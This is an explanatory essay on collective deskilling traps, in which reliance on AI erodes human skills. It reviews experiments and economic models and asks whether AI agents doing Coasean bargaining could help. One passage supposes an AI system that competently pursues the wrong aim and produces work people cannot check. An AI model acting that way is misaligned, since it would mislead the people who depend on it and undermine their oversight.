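# Can AI agents coordinate people out of a collective loss of skills?

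## What is a collective deskilling trap?

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The worry is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI systems now write software, read medical images and draft reports, work that people used to learn through years of practice. Some writers use the word only for skills a person once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, for example, defines deskilling as atrophy through disuse. The wider definition also covers trainees who never learn the skill. The distinction matters little to an employer or a country, since either way nobody can do the work. Deskilling is called enfeeblement when it goes so far that people can no longer run, check or redirect the systems they depend on.

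A collective deskilling trap is a situation in which each party does better by relying on AI, yet all end up worse off than if all had kept their skills. It can arise even when nobody is foolish or short-sighted, because it results from an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. For example, a hospital that stops training young radiologists saves the cost of teaching them, while much of the loss falls on other hospitals that would later have hired them.

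AI agents might help provide a remedy because they can both work and negotiate. An AI representative is an AI agent that faithfully pursues the interests of one person or organisation, its principal, in dealings with others. If every firm and every person had one, the representatives might strike bargains that their principals never manage to strike themselves. Whether that would help depends first on whether people are losing skills at all, and then on how the trap works.

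### Evidence of skill loss

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a strict test for deskilling. People who have worked with an algorithm for a while are deskilled if, once it is removed, they make worse decisions than they would have if they had never had its help. A fall in performance alone is not enough. Few studies come close to meeting this test over months or years.

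The best-known field study of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-spotting AI tool in late 2021. Because the tool then ran only on some days, the researchers could compare 795 colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

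The study does not show that AI caused the fall. The comparison was not randomised, and the mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres carried out almost twice as many procedures in the second period as in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody can check this because the researchers did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

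A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases (before AI, with AI and after its removal). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. That difference is well within chance, although the margin of error still allows for a fall to about 23%. Both results can be true, because the Polish doctors were assessed on procedures without AI while they were still using it for other patients, and the Norwegian doctors after the tool had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, since a doctor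 can recover attention much faster than a lost skill.

The evidence is firmer for learners, because researchers have been able to assign the AI at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to write code with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, 52 mostly junior engineers took part and completed a quiz without AI shortly afterwards. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant group finished the task about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

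How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Groups that small prove little, and the participants chose their own way of working. The experiment shows that the AI group learned less from one short task, but not that anyone lost a skill or that the group would still have lagged a month later.

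Larger experiments found the same short-run effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the reading comprehension experiment, people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 76% of the test problems, against 89% in the group that never had one. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises, those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice and 17% worse in the exam without it. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes the same limitation in their results and those of Shen and Tamkin.

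AI can also teach. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Those who had used AI to explain ideas kept their gains better than those who had used it to produce text. So it seems safe to say that people tend to learn less of a job when they let AI do the part they would have learned from. No experiment has run long enough to show how that affects a profession over ten years.

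### A hundred firms

Suppose a skill depends on practice that AI displaces, and somebody has to pay to keep the practice going. An industry has 100 firms, which all hire experienced staff from the same labour market. Training juniors costs a firm 10 a year, net of the value of their work. AI raises this net cost because it now does the routine jobs that used to offset the expense of training. Each firm's programme adds to the shared pool of skilled staff, and this is worth 0.3 a year to every firm, including the one that runs the programme. If *k* firms train, a firm that trains nets 0.3*k* − 10 a year and a firm that does not nets 0.3*k*.

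| What one firm nets in a year | The other 99 train | None of the others train |
|---|---|---|
| It trains | 20 | −9.7 |
| It stops | 29.7 | 0 |

Stopping is better by 9.7 in both columns and for any number of other trainers in between. It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a firm whatever the others do. All 100 firms stop and net 0, although each would net 20 if all of them trained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is dominant for each player although all would gain if all cooperated. A firm that closes its programme gains 9.7 but imposes an externality of 29.7 in total on the other 99 firms.

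An assurance game looks similar but is much easier to escape, because cooperating is best for each player as long as enough others cooperate. If the firms shared a college that stayed open only while most of them sent their juniors, and sending juniors paid for itself whenever it was open, each firm would need only confidence that enough others would take part. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence doesn't help, because a firm that is certain the other 99 will train still gains 9.7 by stopping.

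The numbers in the example were chosen for easy arithmetic, and none of the experiments above estimates them. But they reflect the fact that workers take their skills with them when they leave. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, observe that part of the return on keeping a worker skilled goes to the worker or to another employer. This alone does not create a trap. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that trainees in a competitive market would pay for portable training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn. Singh and colleagues add, from their own model, that a firm may keep its workers in practice to attract ambitious recruits. Where trainees can afford to pay, or where good training attracts good applicants, a firm's own return rises above 0.3. The example describes an industry in which it stays far below 10.

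Suppose every firm has an AI representative that is perfectly faithful to it. When a manager asks whether to keep the training programme, the agent works out that the programme costs the firm 10 and returns 0.3, so it advises closing the programme to avoid a net loss of 9.7. The other 99 agents give the same advice for the same reason, the programmes close, and every firm ends the year at 0 instead of 20. No AI has malfunctioned, and a more capable one would have given the same advice, because the advice was correct. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, often means fidelity to the user, but here fidelity to each user does not remove the trap.

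A collective deskilling trap differs from weakness of will, which a faithful AI could do a great deal to help with. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess students. All of them received AI tips at moments the platform chose, and some could also request help whenever they wanted. Those who could request help improved by 30%, and the rest by 64%. The students knew that relying on requested help hurt their learning, but they requested it more as the weeks went by. Knowledge at Wharton adds that the gap was still there weeks after training ended. An AI that served a student's long-term aims could ration its help, and the student would be better off. In a collective trap, however, a firm that keeps its training programme while the others close theirs is worse off in both the short and the long term.

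### When a lost skill is a loss

There is a trap only if the skill is worth more than it costs to keep. The value of one programme to each firm, *v*, was 0.3 above. The firms gain from all of them training only if 100*v* is more than 10, so *v* must exceed 0.1. Each firm gains by stopping only if *v* is less than 10. The trap therefore exists when *v* is between 0.1 and 10. If *v* is below 0.1, all the firms are right to stop, and an agreement to keep training would waste their money.

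AI can push *v* below that line. If it does the work better than people would, and nothing else depends on the skill, losing the skill may do no harm. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, and bridges are no worse as a result. Machines do not always erode skills, either. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They say generative AI may be different because it takes over composing thoughts as well as calculating, but they call this a hypothesis with weak support so far.

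Some reasons for keeping skills remain even when AI is very capable. One is that people need to check its work. A better system makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot, and a system that competently pursued the wrong aim would produce work that looked fine to anyone unable to examine it. This is why the gap in finding errors is the most troubling part of Shen and Tamkin's result. A second AI can check the first, but people then need a reason to trust the second. This reason for keeping skills is much weaker where a quick mechanical test can settle whether the work is right. Good checking benefits the firm that uses the work, as well as the customers or patients whom missed errors would harm.

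People also need to cope when the AI fails, meets a case outside its range or is unavailable. Singh and colleagues treat the skilled worker as a fallback. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a conceptual paper without new data, Rohde (2026) argues that organisations often learn the value of experienced people only when something breaks, and that the same people are needed to train their successors. Aviation gives some idea of which skills go first. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their grasp of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures, which are most of what a fallback worker needs. A single firm can plan to hire help in an emergency, but if all 100 firms rely on the same AI and it goes down, there is nobody to hire. Each firm therefore gets only part of the benefit of keeping its own workers skilled,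 and the rest goes to the other firms and the industry's customers.

Self-government is the reason for keeping human skills that depends least on how good the AI is. Citizens who cannot follow how their courts, power grids or tax offices work have little real say in how these ought to work, even if AI runs them faultlessly, and could not easily take them back if they came to want something else. This is enfeeblement, which writers on gradual disempowerment also fear. Someone who judges institutions purely by their results may not accept self-government as a reason to keep skills. If it is one, the benefit goes to all citizens, including those not yet born, and firms do not record it in their accounts.

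An employer's own reasons to train people fade fastest as AI improves, because a more reliable system needs a human fallback less often. Suppose a training programme costs 10 and AI has improved until the programme is worth only 0.05 to each of 100 firms, or 5 in all, but it is still worth 8 to people outside the industry. Closing it would be a loss overall, since its total worth is 13. But the firms would agree to close it even if flawless representatives bargained for them, because it is worth only 5 to them.

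## How does the trap hold, and can a group get back out?

The hundred firms in the example made a single choice in a single year, but real skills develop and fade over much longer periods. If a group regrets giving up a skill, the people who could teach it may have retired, or anyone who tries to relearn it may fall behind for months. Several recent models describe this process over time, and two of them suggest different remedies. In one, a community whose AI is accurate enough can keep its knowledge only under a permanent rule, while in the other a short joint effort can be enough.

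### Learning as a by-product

A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases, which her whole profession shares, and specific knowledge of her patient. Working through a hard case teaches her about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Her reward is the patient's recovery. The addition to general knowledge is an externality, because it helps later doctors but brings her almost nothing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider an AI agent that supplies the specific knowledge. The doctor then makes less effort, so she also adds less to general knowledge.

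In their model a new cohort of people replaces the old one in every period. Each person has to estimate two quantities, one common to everybody and one peculiar to their own case, and in the simplest version succeeds only if both estimates are close enough. The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the shared estimate (the inverse of its variance), and *Y* is the precision of the person's estimate of their own case. *G* is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough. A person who makes effort *e* can expect

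*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*ᵅ/α, where *Y* = *Y*₀ + λ₁*e* + τ.

Here *Y*₀ is what the person knows at the start, τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. Because the two chances multiply, effort is more worthwhile where general knowledge is rich. But effort and AI advice both contribute to *Y*, which has diminishing returns, so better advice makes a person's own effort less worthwhile.

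The stock passes from one cohort to the next according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + λ₂*E*ₜ) + Σ².

The cohort's total effort *E* adds λ₂*E* to the stock. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for instance as new diseases appear. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the stock is 2. A cohort that makes no effort leaves 1.67 to the next, and after ten such cohorts only 0.67 remains. Each cohort must add 0.5 to hold the stock at 2, but only about 0.11 to hold it at 1.

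Nobody in the model takes λ₂*E* into account, because one person's share of it is negligible and the benefit goes entirely to later cohorts. Each person's best level of effort also doesn't depend on what their contemporaries do. Making only as much effort as is worthwhile for them personally is therefore a dominant strategy, just as closing the training programme was for each firm.

### When the stock collapses

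General knowledge can shrink or disappear, depending on how sharply people cut their effort when it pays less. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In the model, it equals 1/(α − 1). Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a collapse can sustain itself only if this elasticity is above 4.

The threshold elasticity is 4 because, at that value, the effort people make and the effort needed to maintain a small stock fall at the same rate as the stock shrinks. When the stock is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to about a quarter. It also cuts the reward for effort by about 29%, because the chance of a close estimate falls with the square root of the stock. With an elasticity of 2, people respond by halving their effort, which is still more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth,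 and the stock keeps falling.

If effort is that elastic and the AI's accuracy is below a critical level, there are two stable states, one with a high stock of knowledge and one with none, with a tipping point between them. As the AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises, so a community needs a larger stock to avoid collapse. Above the critical level, the high state no longer exists, and the stock falls to zero however large it was at the start. If effort is less elastic, there is no tipping point, but more accurate advice still lowers the stock in the long run.

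This is why welfare first rises and then falls as AI advice improves, though for some parameter values it falls from the start. Early improvements correct many bad decisions while reducing general knowledge only slightly. Later ones add less, because people already know their own cases well, and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it is left. After a complete collapse welfare is zero, because the value of even perfect advice is multiplied by general knowledge, which is then zero. This result depends on the strong assumption that specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That assumption is more plausible when a doctor has to interpret a recommendation than when an AI agent carries out the whole job.

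Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding noise to it. If the stock of general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, until people have rebuilt enough knowledge to pass the tipping point. The regulator then permanently caps accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. The MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes both phases as necessary in general, but in the paper itself a community with a large enough stock can skip the first.

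The group needs the cap if the available AI is above the critical accuracy, because without it the stock of knowledge would start to shrink again. A moratorium can work only if knowledge is still above a tipping point, which exists in the model even without AI. Below that point, people have so little reason to learn that even a complete ban would not bring the knowledge back.

A regulator who capped accuracy would also have little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy, the level that brings on the collapse. A self-sustaining collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the critical one. A cap set 25% above the best accuracy would therefore cause the collapse.

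### Objections, and the missing mentors

Nobody has measured the elasticity that all this depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) list this among five objections to the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They call the elasticity the most important thing to measure next, and expect it to vary widely between occupations. Licences, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning, whatever an AI can tell them. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. A collapse is therefore most plausible where learning is voluntary and nobody checks it.

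Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is such a place. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found about a quarter fewer questions there in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar platforms. They add that programmers may now be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where other programmers can't read it.

A second criticism is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of general knowledge in every period. The worst outcome is then a low but positive stock instead of zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock in both the best and the worst outcome. However, the extension holds the AI's own discoveries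 constant while its advice improves, and in practice the same advances tend to improve both. If discoveries grow fast enough, the stock could rise even as people learn less, though people might still lose the ability to check that knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the remedy is feasible, since no developer gains by making its own product worse. They would rather improve how people pool what they learn. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and the critical accuracy. But in large communities the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share their knowledge, so each tenfold increase in that number raises it by the same fixed amount. In another extension, AI also improves the pooling. Even if that improvement is exponential in the AI's accuracy, the stock of knowledge still runs down unless the exponential rate exceeds a critical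 value. Better pooling seems worthwhile anyway, but it may only postpone the problem.

The people in the model are all alike and live for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts who no longer work for the private rewards that AI replaces, and who pass on knowledge because they care about their successors or their standing. Even a few such people would keep adding some knowledge, which, as Robbins notes, has the same mathematical effect as the fixed contribution from AI. The objection rules out a complete collapse but is less effective against a slow decline, because new mentors have to come from today's learners. A profession whose juniors stop learning now will still have mentors for twenty or thirty years, but nobody to replace them when they are gone.

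People in the model also don't live long enough to benefit from the knowledge their own cohort creates, so no bargain among the living could make them better off. Real careers last for decades, so working people have some reason of their own to agree to a bargain, even though much of the benefit still goes to later cohorts.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people cannot write down and can learn only by working beside someone who has it. Each novice works for one mentor and ends up as skilled as that mentor. Novices have no savings, and they cannot borrow to pay for a better mentor because a lender cannot repossess knowledge. They can pay only with their labour, and their wage cannot fall below zero.

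Automating entry-level work makes that labour less valuable. The best experts take on fewer novices, and the other novices go to weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Output rises immediately. But more novices now learn from mediocre mentors and later become mediocre mentors themselves, so the best methods spread more slowly, and growth can fall. This can happen even if no entry-level jobs are lost, so it could fail to show up in employment figures.

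Becker's argument stops working once trainees' pay reaches zero, because they can't accept any less. The places with the best mentors reach that point first. Automation can also increase the total number of novices trained, if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go.

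### Skills that fade with disuse

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies people who can relearn what they have lost. Each person works either with AI or without it and has a skill *s* between 0 and 1. The payoffs are

without AI: *s*

with AI: *b* − *cx*

where *b* is the benefit of AI, *x* is the share of people using it, and *c* reflects the fact that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. Skill grows with practice and erodes without it:

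without AI: d*s*/d*t* = λ_H(1 − *s*)

with AI: d*s*/d*t* = −λ_A*s*

From time to time, each person looks at someone chosen at random. If the two work differently, the first copies the second with probability ½ + 0.4 × (the second's payoff − the first's payoff).

This example assumes a benefit of 0.6, no crowding (*c* = 0), and equal speeds of learning and erosion. Lambiotte's timescale ratio is twice the speed at which skills change, divided by the rate at which people reconsider how they work. At a ratio of 0.4, if people reconsider about once a week, their skills take about five weeks to adjust. The weeks are only an illustration, since Lambiotte did not fit the model to data.

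If everyone is an expert, each earns 1, and someone who tries AI earns 0.6. An expert who looks at the AI user copies them with probability 0.34, while the AI user copies an expert with probability 0.66, so AI use dies out. Experts adopt AI permanently only if its benefit exceeds 1.

If everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, a person who goes back to working without it (a "returner") earns nothing at first and needs about four and a half weeks of practice to reach a skill of 0.6. Until then, the returner earns less than everybody else and is likely to copy them and give up. Lambiotte's formulas imply that only about 6% of returners last long enough to reach 0.6. Each returner wins over about 0.57 other people on average before giving up, so the movement dies out. The population goes back by itself only if this average is above one, which at these speeds requires a benefit below 0.32.

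For any benefit between 0.32 and 1, both states are stable. At a benefit of 0.6, a population of experts stays expert and earns 1 each, while a population of AI users stays dependent and earns 0.6 each. The tipping point is 59% adoption, where the average skill of people who work without AI is also 0.6. Above that point, more of them have only recently stopped using AI and have little skill, so AI looks better by comparison and adoption keeps growing.

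The figure of 59% holds only once skills have had time to adjust to the way people work. Lambiotte simulated populations that all started with 70% adoption and the same average skill. Who held the skill determined whether a population went back to working without AI or became wholly dependent on it. The same amount of skill counted for about three times as much among people working without AI as among AI users, who were losing it. A survey of average skill could therefore miss the danger.

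### Relearning speed and erosion speed

In Lambiotte's model, the speed at which a skill erodes makes no difference to whether a fully dependent population can return. Its members have already lost the whole skill, so a return depends on whether they can relearn it fast enough that they don't give up first. If people relearn twice as fast, the benefit below which the population returns by itself rises from 0.32 to 0.49. At a benefit of 0.6, they would have to relearn at a little more than three times the original speed.

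The faster skills erode, the more easily a group tips into dependence. With a benefit of 0.6, the tipping point is at 71% adoption if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, 59% if the speeds are equal, and 48% if skills erode twice as fast. Tools that keep their users thinking would slow the erosion and help a group that has not yet tipped, but retraining is the better choice for one that has.

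A temporary increase in the benefit of using AI can also cause lasting dependence. In another set of simulations, where a few people tried out AI or gave it up at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When the increase lasted 15 weeks, every population returned to its earlier behavior. When it lasted 17 weeks, none did, even though the benefit had fallen back to 0.6. When skills eroded faster, a shorter increase was enough to cause lasting dependence.

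Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, found a similar trap in a closely related model. With moderate crowding, adoption jumps up when the benefit reaches about 0.925 and drops back only when it has fallen to about 0.325. Strong crowding removes the trap, because AI-assisted work loses its appeal as it becomes common, and the population settles into a mixture. Making AI output more varied would therefore fix the sameness but, by weakening crowding, make dependence harder to reverse. Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, consider another drawback of wide use, that AI systems trained on the output of earlier ones can lose accuracy and diversity.

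The people in Lambiotte's model imitate others and don't plan. They compare current earnings and ignore what they would earn after some practice. Without crowding, a returner's earnings don't depend on what anyone else does, so a person who looked ahead could go back alone. At a benefit of 0.6, they would make up their early losses after about eleven weeks and be better off from then on. They would need patience, or an AI representative that does the calculation and advises them to persist, but not an agreement with others. In this form, Lambiotte's trap is closer to the chess students' weakness of will than to a collective deskilling trap.

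The trap becomes collective when relearning a skill depends on other people, as it usually does outside the model. Someone who wants to relearn it may need teachers, colleagues to practise with, or employers who still hire for it. This creates an assurance game, like the firms' shared college, in which even a patient person can't go back alone but everyone could go back together.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model with this kind of interdependence built in. Workers learn from the tasks that firms have not automated, but firms ignore the effect on learning because skills belong to the industry rather than to any one employer. When skilled workers are plentiful, their wages are low, so firms automate little and people go on learning. A shortage of skilled workers raises wages and leads firms to automate more, which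 keeps skilled workers scarce. Both states can sustain themselves, and moving between them is slow. Afrouzi and colleagues also find that the market fails only when technology is neither very expensive nor very cheap. When it is cheap enough, even a planner who cared about learning would automate everything.

### A pause or a permanent rule

If everyone in Lambiotte's dependent population stops using AI at the same time, their skill passes 0.6 after a little under five weeks. From then on, anyone who tries AI earns less than the people around them, so the group stays off AI without any further agreement. Each person loses about two weeks' worth of AI-assisted output during the pause. The pause has to last until people have relearned enough. Getting adoption below 59% is not sufficient, because people who have stopped using AI but are still unskilled would soon drift back to it. For a profession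 in which skills take five years to adjust instead of five weeks, the same arithmetic gives a pause of about four and a half years and a loss of about two years' output. A pause that long is much harder to agree on, though it is still temporary.

A pause would have no lasting effect on the hundred firms. If they all trained juniors for five years under an agreement that then expired, each would still gain by stopping, so all would stop. The same is true of the communities studied by Acemoglu and colleagues once AI advice is above the critical accuracy. A moratorium can restore the stock of knowledge, but only a permanent cap can maintain it. Where defection is dominant, the agreement has to bind for as long as members would gain by defecting.

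A group's way out depends on whether each member would want to practise if they were certain that all the others would keep practising. If so, the members need to coordinate only once, and a contract that takes effect only when enough people have signed might help them do it. If not, they need an arrangement that keeps working year after year even though members would rather leave it.

Whether a pause in AI use leads to a lasting recovery can change as AI improves. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, if the AI is below the critical accuracy, a community can rebuild its knowledge during a moratorium and keep most of it without a cap. If the AI later passes the critical accuracy, the recovery doesn't last. In Lambiotte's model, a pause stops working once the benefit of AI exceeds 1. By then, though, AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, so people have a reason to go back only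 if their skill benefits other people.

Delay can also slow relearning. Lambiotte treats the speed of relearning as fixed, but if tacit knowledge passes only from person to person, as Ide assumes, the speed depends on how many experts are left to teach. A profession that waits until its last good practitioners have retired would have to rediscover the skill, even if everyone who remained agreed to relearn it.

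## What could AI agents do that people cannot do for themselves?

Each of the 100 firms would net 20 a year if they all trained juniors, so an obvious remedy is for them to agree to do so. But an agreement among 100 parties has high transaction costs, which are the time and money spent finding the other parties, agreeing terms with them and enforcing the agreement. Optimists about AI agents think that agents could lower these costs enough to make such agreements routine.

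### The Coase theorem

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and trample the crops. Suppose a third steer would earn the rancher $2 but destroy $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he won't keep the steer. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer him between $2 and $3 to give it up, and both gain if he accepts. The steer then goes under either law. If it would earn the rancher $4, it stays under either law, because he would still profit after paying $3 in compensation, and the farmer wouldn't pay more than $3 to remove it. So the law affects who pays whom but doesn't change the number of cattle.

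Coasean bargaining is economists' term for this kind of private deal between those who cause an externality and those who bear it. The general claim about such deals, the Coase theorem, has dozens of versions, some of them false. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) gives one that holds as a matter of logic. If people are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will use resources efficiently regardless of who holds the rights at the start. Here, "efficiently" means that no further deal could benefit anyone without harming someone else.

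The stronger claim, that they will reach the *same* outcome whoever holds the rights, requires two more conditions. People must have enough wealth to express what something is worth to them. And moving money between people must not change which outcome is efficient (in technical terms, utility functions must be uniformly affine in private goods).

Zero transaction costs is a much stricter condition than it sounds. Medema defines it to mean that the law fully specifies every right, people can compensate each other for any loss, and information is free, so everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. Without that information, bargainers can bluff. The rancher may insist that the steer earns him $2.90 while the farmer insists that it does only $2.10 of damage, and a deal that would have helped both falls through. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show that transaction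 costs can be high even when there are few parties and nothing prevents them from talking.

In larger groups, bargaining can also go on forever. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example in which no deal among some of the parties is stable, because others can always propose a different one. Coase replied that such cases had not changed his views.

Coase never thought that real bargaining was free. The negotiation result takes up only 14 of his paper's 44 pages, and much of the rest concerns what happens when deals are costly. People then make a deal only if they gain more from it than it costs to make. To be useful, AI agents therefore only have to bring transaction costs below the gains from deals that people now leave unmade.

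Vendrov and Stowers reason in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that if people are missing a deal that would benefit everyone, high transaction costs must be the cause. This is correct only if "transaction costs" covers everything that can block a deal, including bluffing. An agent that only sends messages faster removes a small part of those costs.

### Five costs of a deal

Coase listed the work involved in a transaction: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms on offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and inspecting the results. People do most of this work, which is the kind AI agents are getting good at. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the economics of advanced AI, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to do it at very low marginal cost. They describe which costs would fall but do not measure by how much.

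Finding the other parties is probably the easiest part to automate. A person who wants a job done might get three quotes, while an agent could ask for hundreds at once. An agent could also find people who don't yet know that an externality affects them. The search uses little computing power, but the data may not be free. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

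The agent then has to learn what its own principal wants. It can ask questions and watch choices, as when a house-hunting agent notices that its client always prefers houses near parks. This takes some of the principal's time, and mistakes may do more harm than the lost time. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things at once, so the buyer's agent has more to get wrong. A firm deciding what trained staff are worth is more like the buyer, because the answer depends on how fast its people leave, how good AI will be in ten years and how badly things go when the AI fails.

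Negotiating is hard for people because they get tired and have other things to do. An agent can carry on many negotiations at once and keep each one open for months. But if the agent with more computing power gets better terms, both sides have a reason to buy more. Shahidi and colleagues think the price of an agent's services could then rise with the stakes, as lawyers' fees often do.

Checking whether someone has kept their side of a deal takes little work if the facts are already in a digital record, such as whether a lorry entered a street. It still takes a lot of work if somebody has to go and look. An agent can make payment almost free by holding money in escrow (with a neutral third party) and releasing it once the other side has done its part, though the money is tied up in the meantime. Cheap payment makes very small deals possible. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the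 aims of a British research programme, gives the example of a deal over two pence worth of pollution, which nobody today would draft a contract for.

Lower costs can determine whether firms make a deal. Suppose each of the 100 firms had to negotiate with and monitor the other 99, at a cost of 0.5 a year per partner. Each would spend 49.5 on a deal for universal training, which is worth only 20 to it, so it would be right to refuse. If agents cut the cost by 99%, each firm would spend about 0.5 and gain 19.5 overall.

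### A society of advocates

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest version of the optimistic case. Its author, Krier, works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In the essay, everyone has an AI agent that knows their circumstances well and negotiates constantly with other people's agents. The parent of a child with asthma might ask a high price for allowing diesel fumes in their street. A delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, and either pay the residents or send the lorry another way. If a neighbour in labour needed a clear road to the hospital, the residents' agents would charge nothing.

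Many externalities persist because each victim loses too little to make organising worthwhile. Krier suggests that if a factory's owners wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Unions and residents' associations already do this kind of work, but they take years to build and need members who turn up to meetings. A coalition of agents could form over one small issue and dissolve the same day.

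A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street has a different problem, since any of them could demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it price for the developer. If the deal goes through, all members are paid at the same rate. Krier argues that members would then do best to be honest, because asking for too much could kill the deal without raising their own payment. This argument holds only for members whose figures don't affect the common price.

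Krier would still have the state guarantee the framework by defining rights, running the courts that make a delivery company pay what its agent promised, and banning some actions outright. Some things would not be for sale. On questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents could take part in votes that count everyone equally, whatever their wealth.

The essay acknowledges several limits. Agents can't decide which rights bargaining should start from, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics. The choice matters a great deal for skills. In the example of the 100 firms, each firm is free to close its training programme, so anyone who wants it kept open has to pay.

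Unequal wealth is another limit. A poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash, even though the pollution seriously harms him. Krier proposes that governments provide a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as they provide public defenders. This would give the farmer a competent negotiator, but he would still need the cash.

Some harms can't be priced. Nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and Krier says that preventing such things is the state's job. Krier does not discuss enfeeblement, but it might belong in this category if it became irreversible. He also accepts that a government can break its own promises, because no higher authority enforces them.

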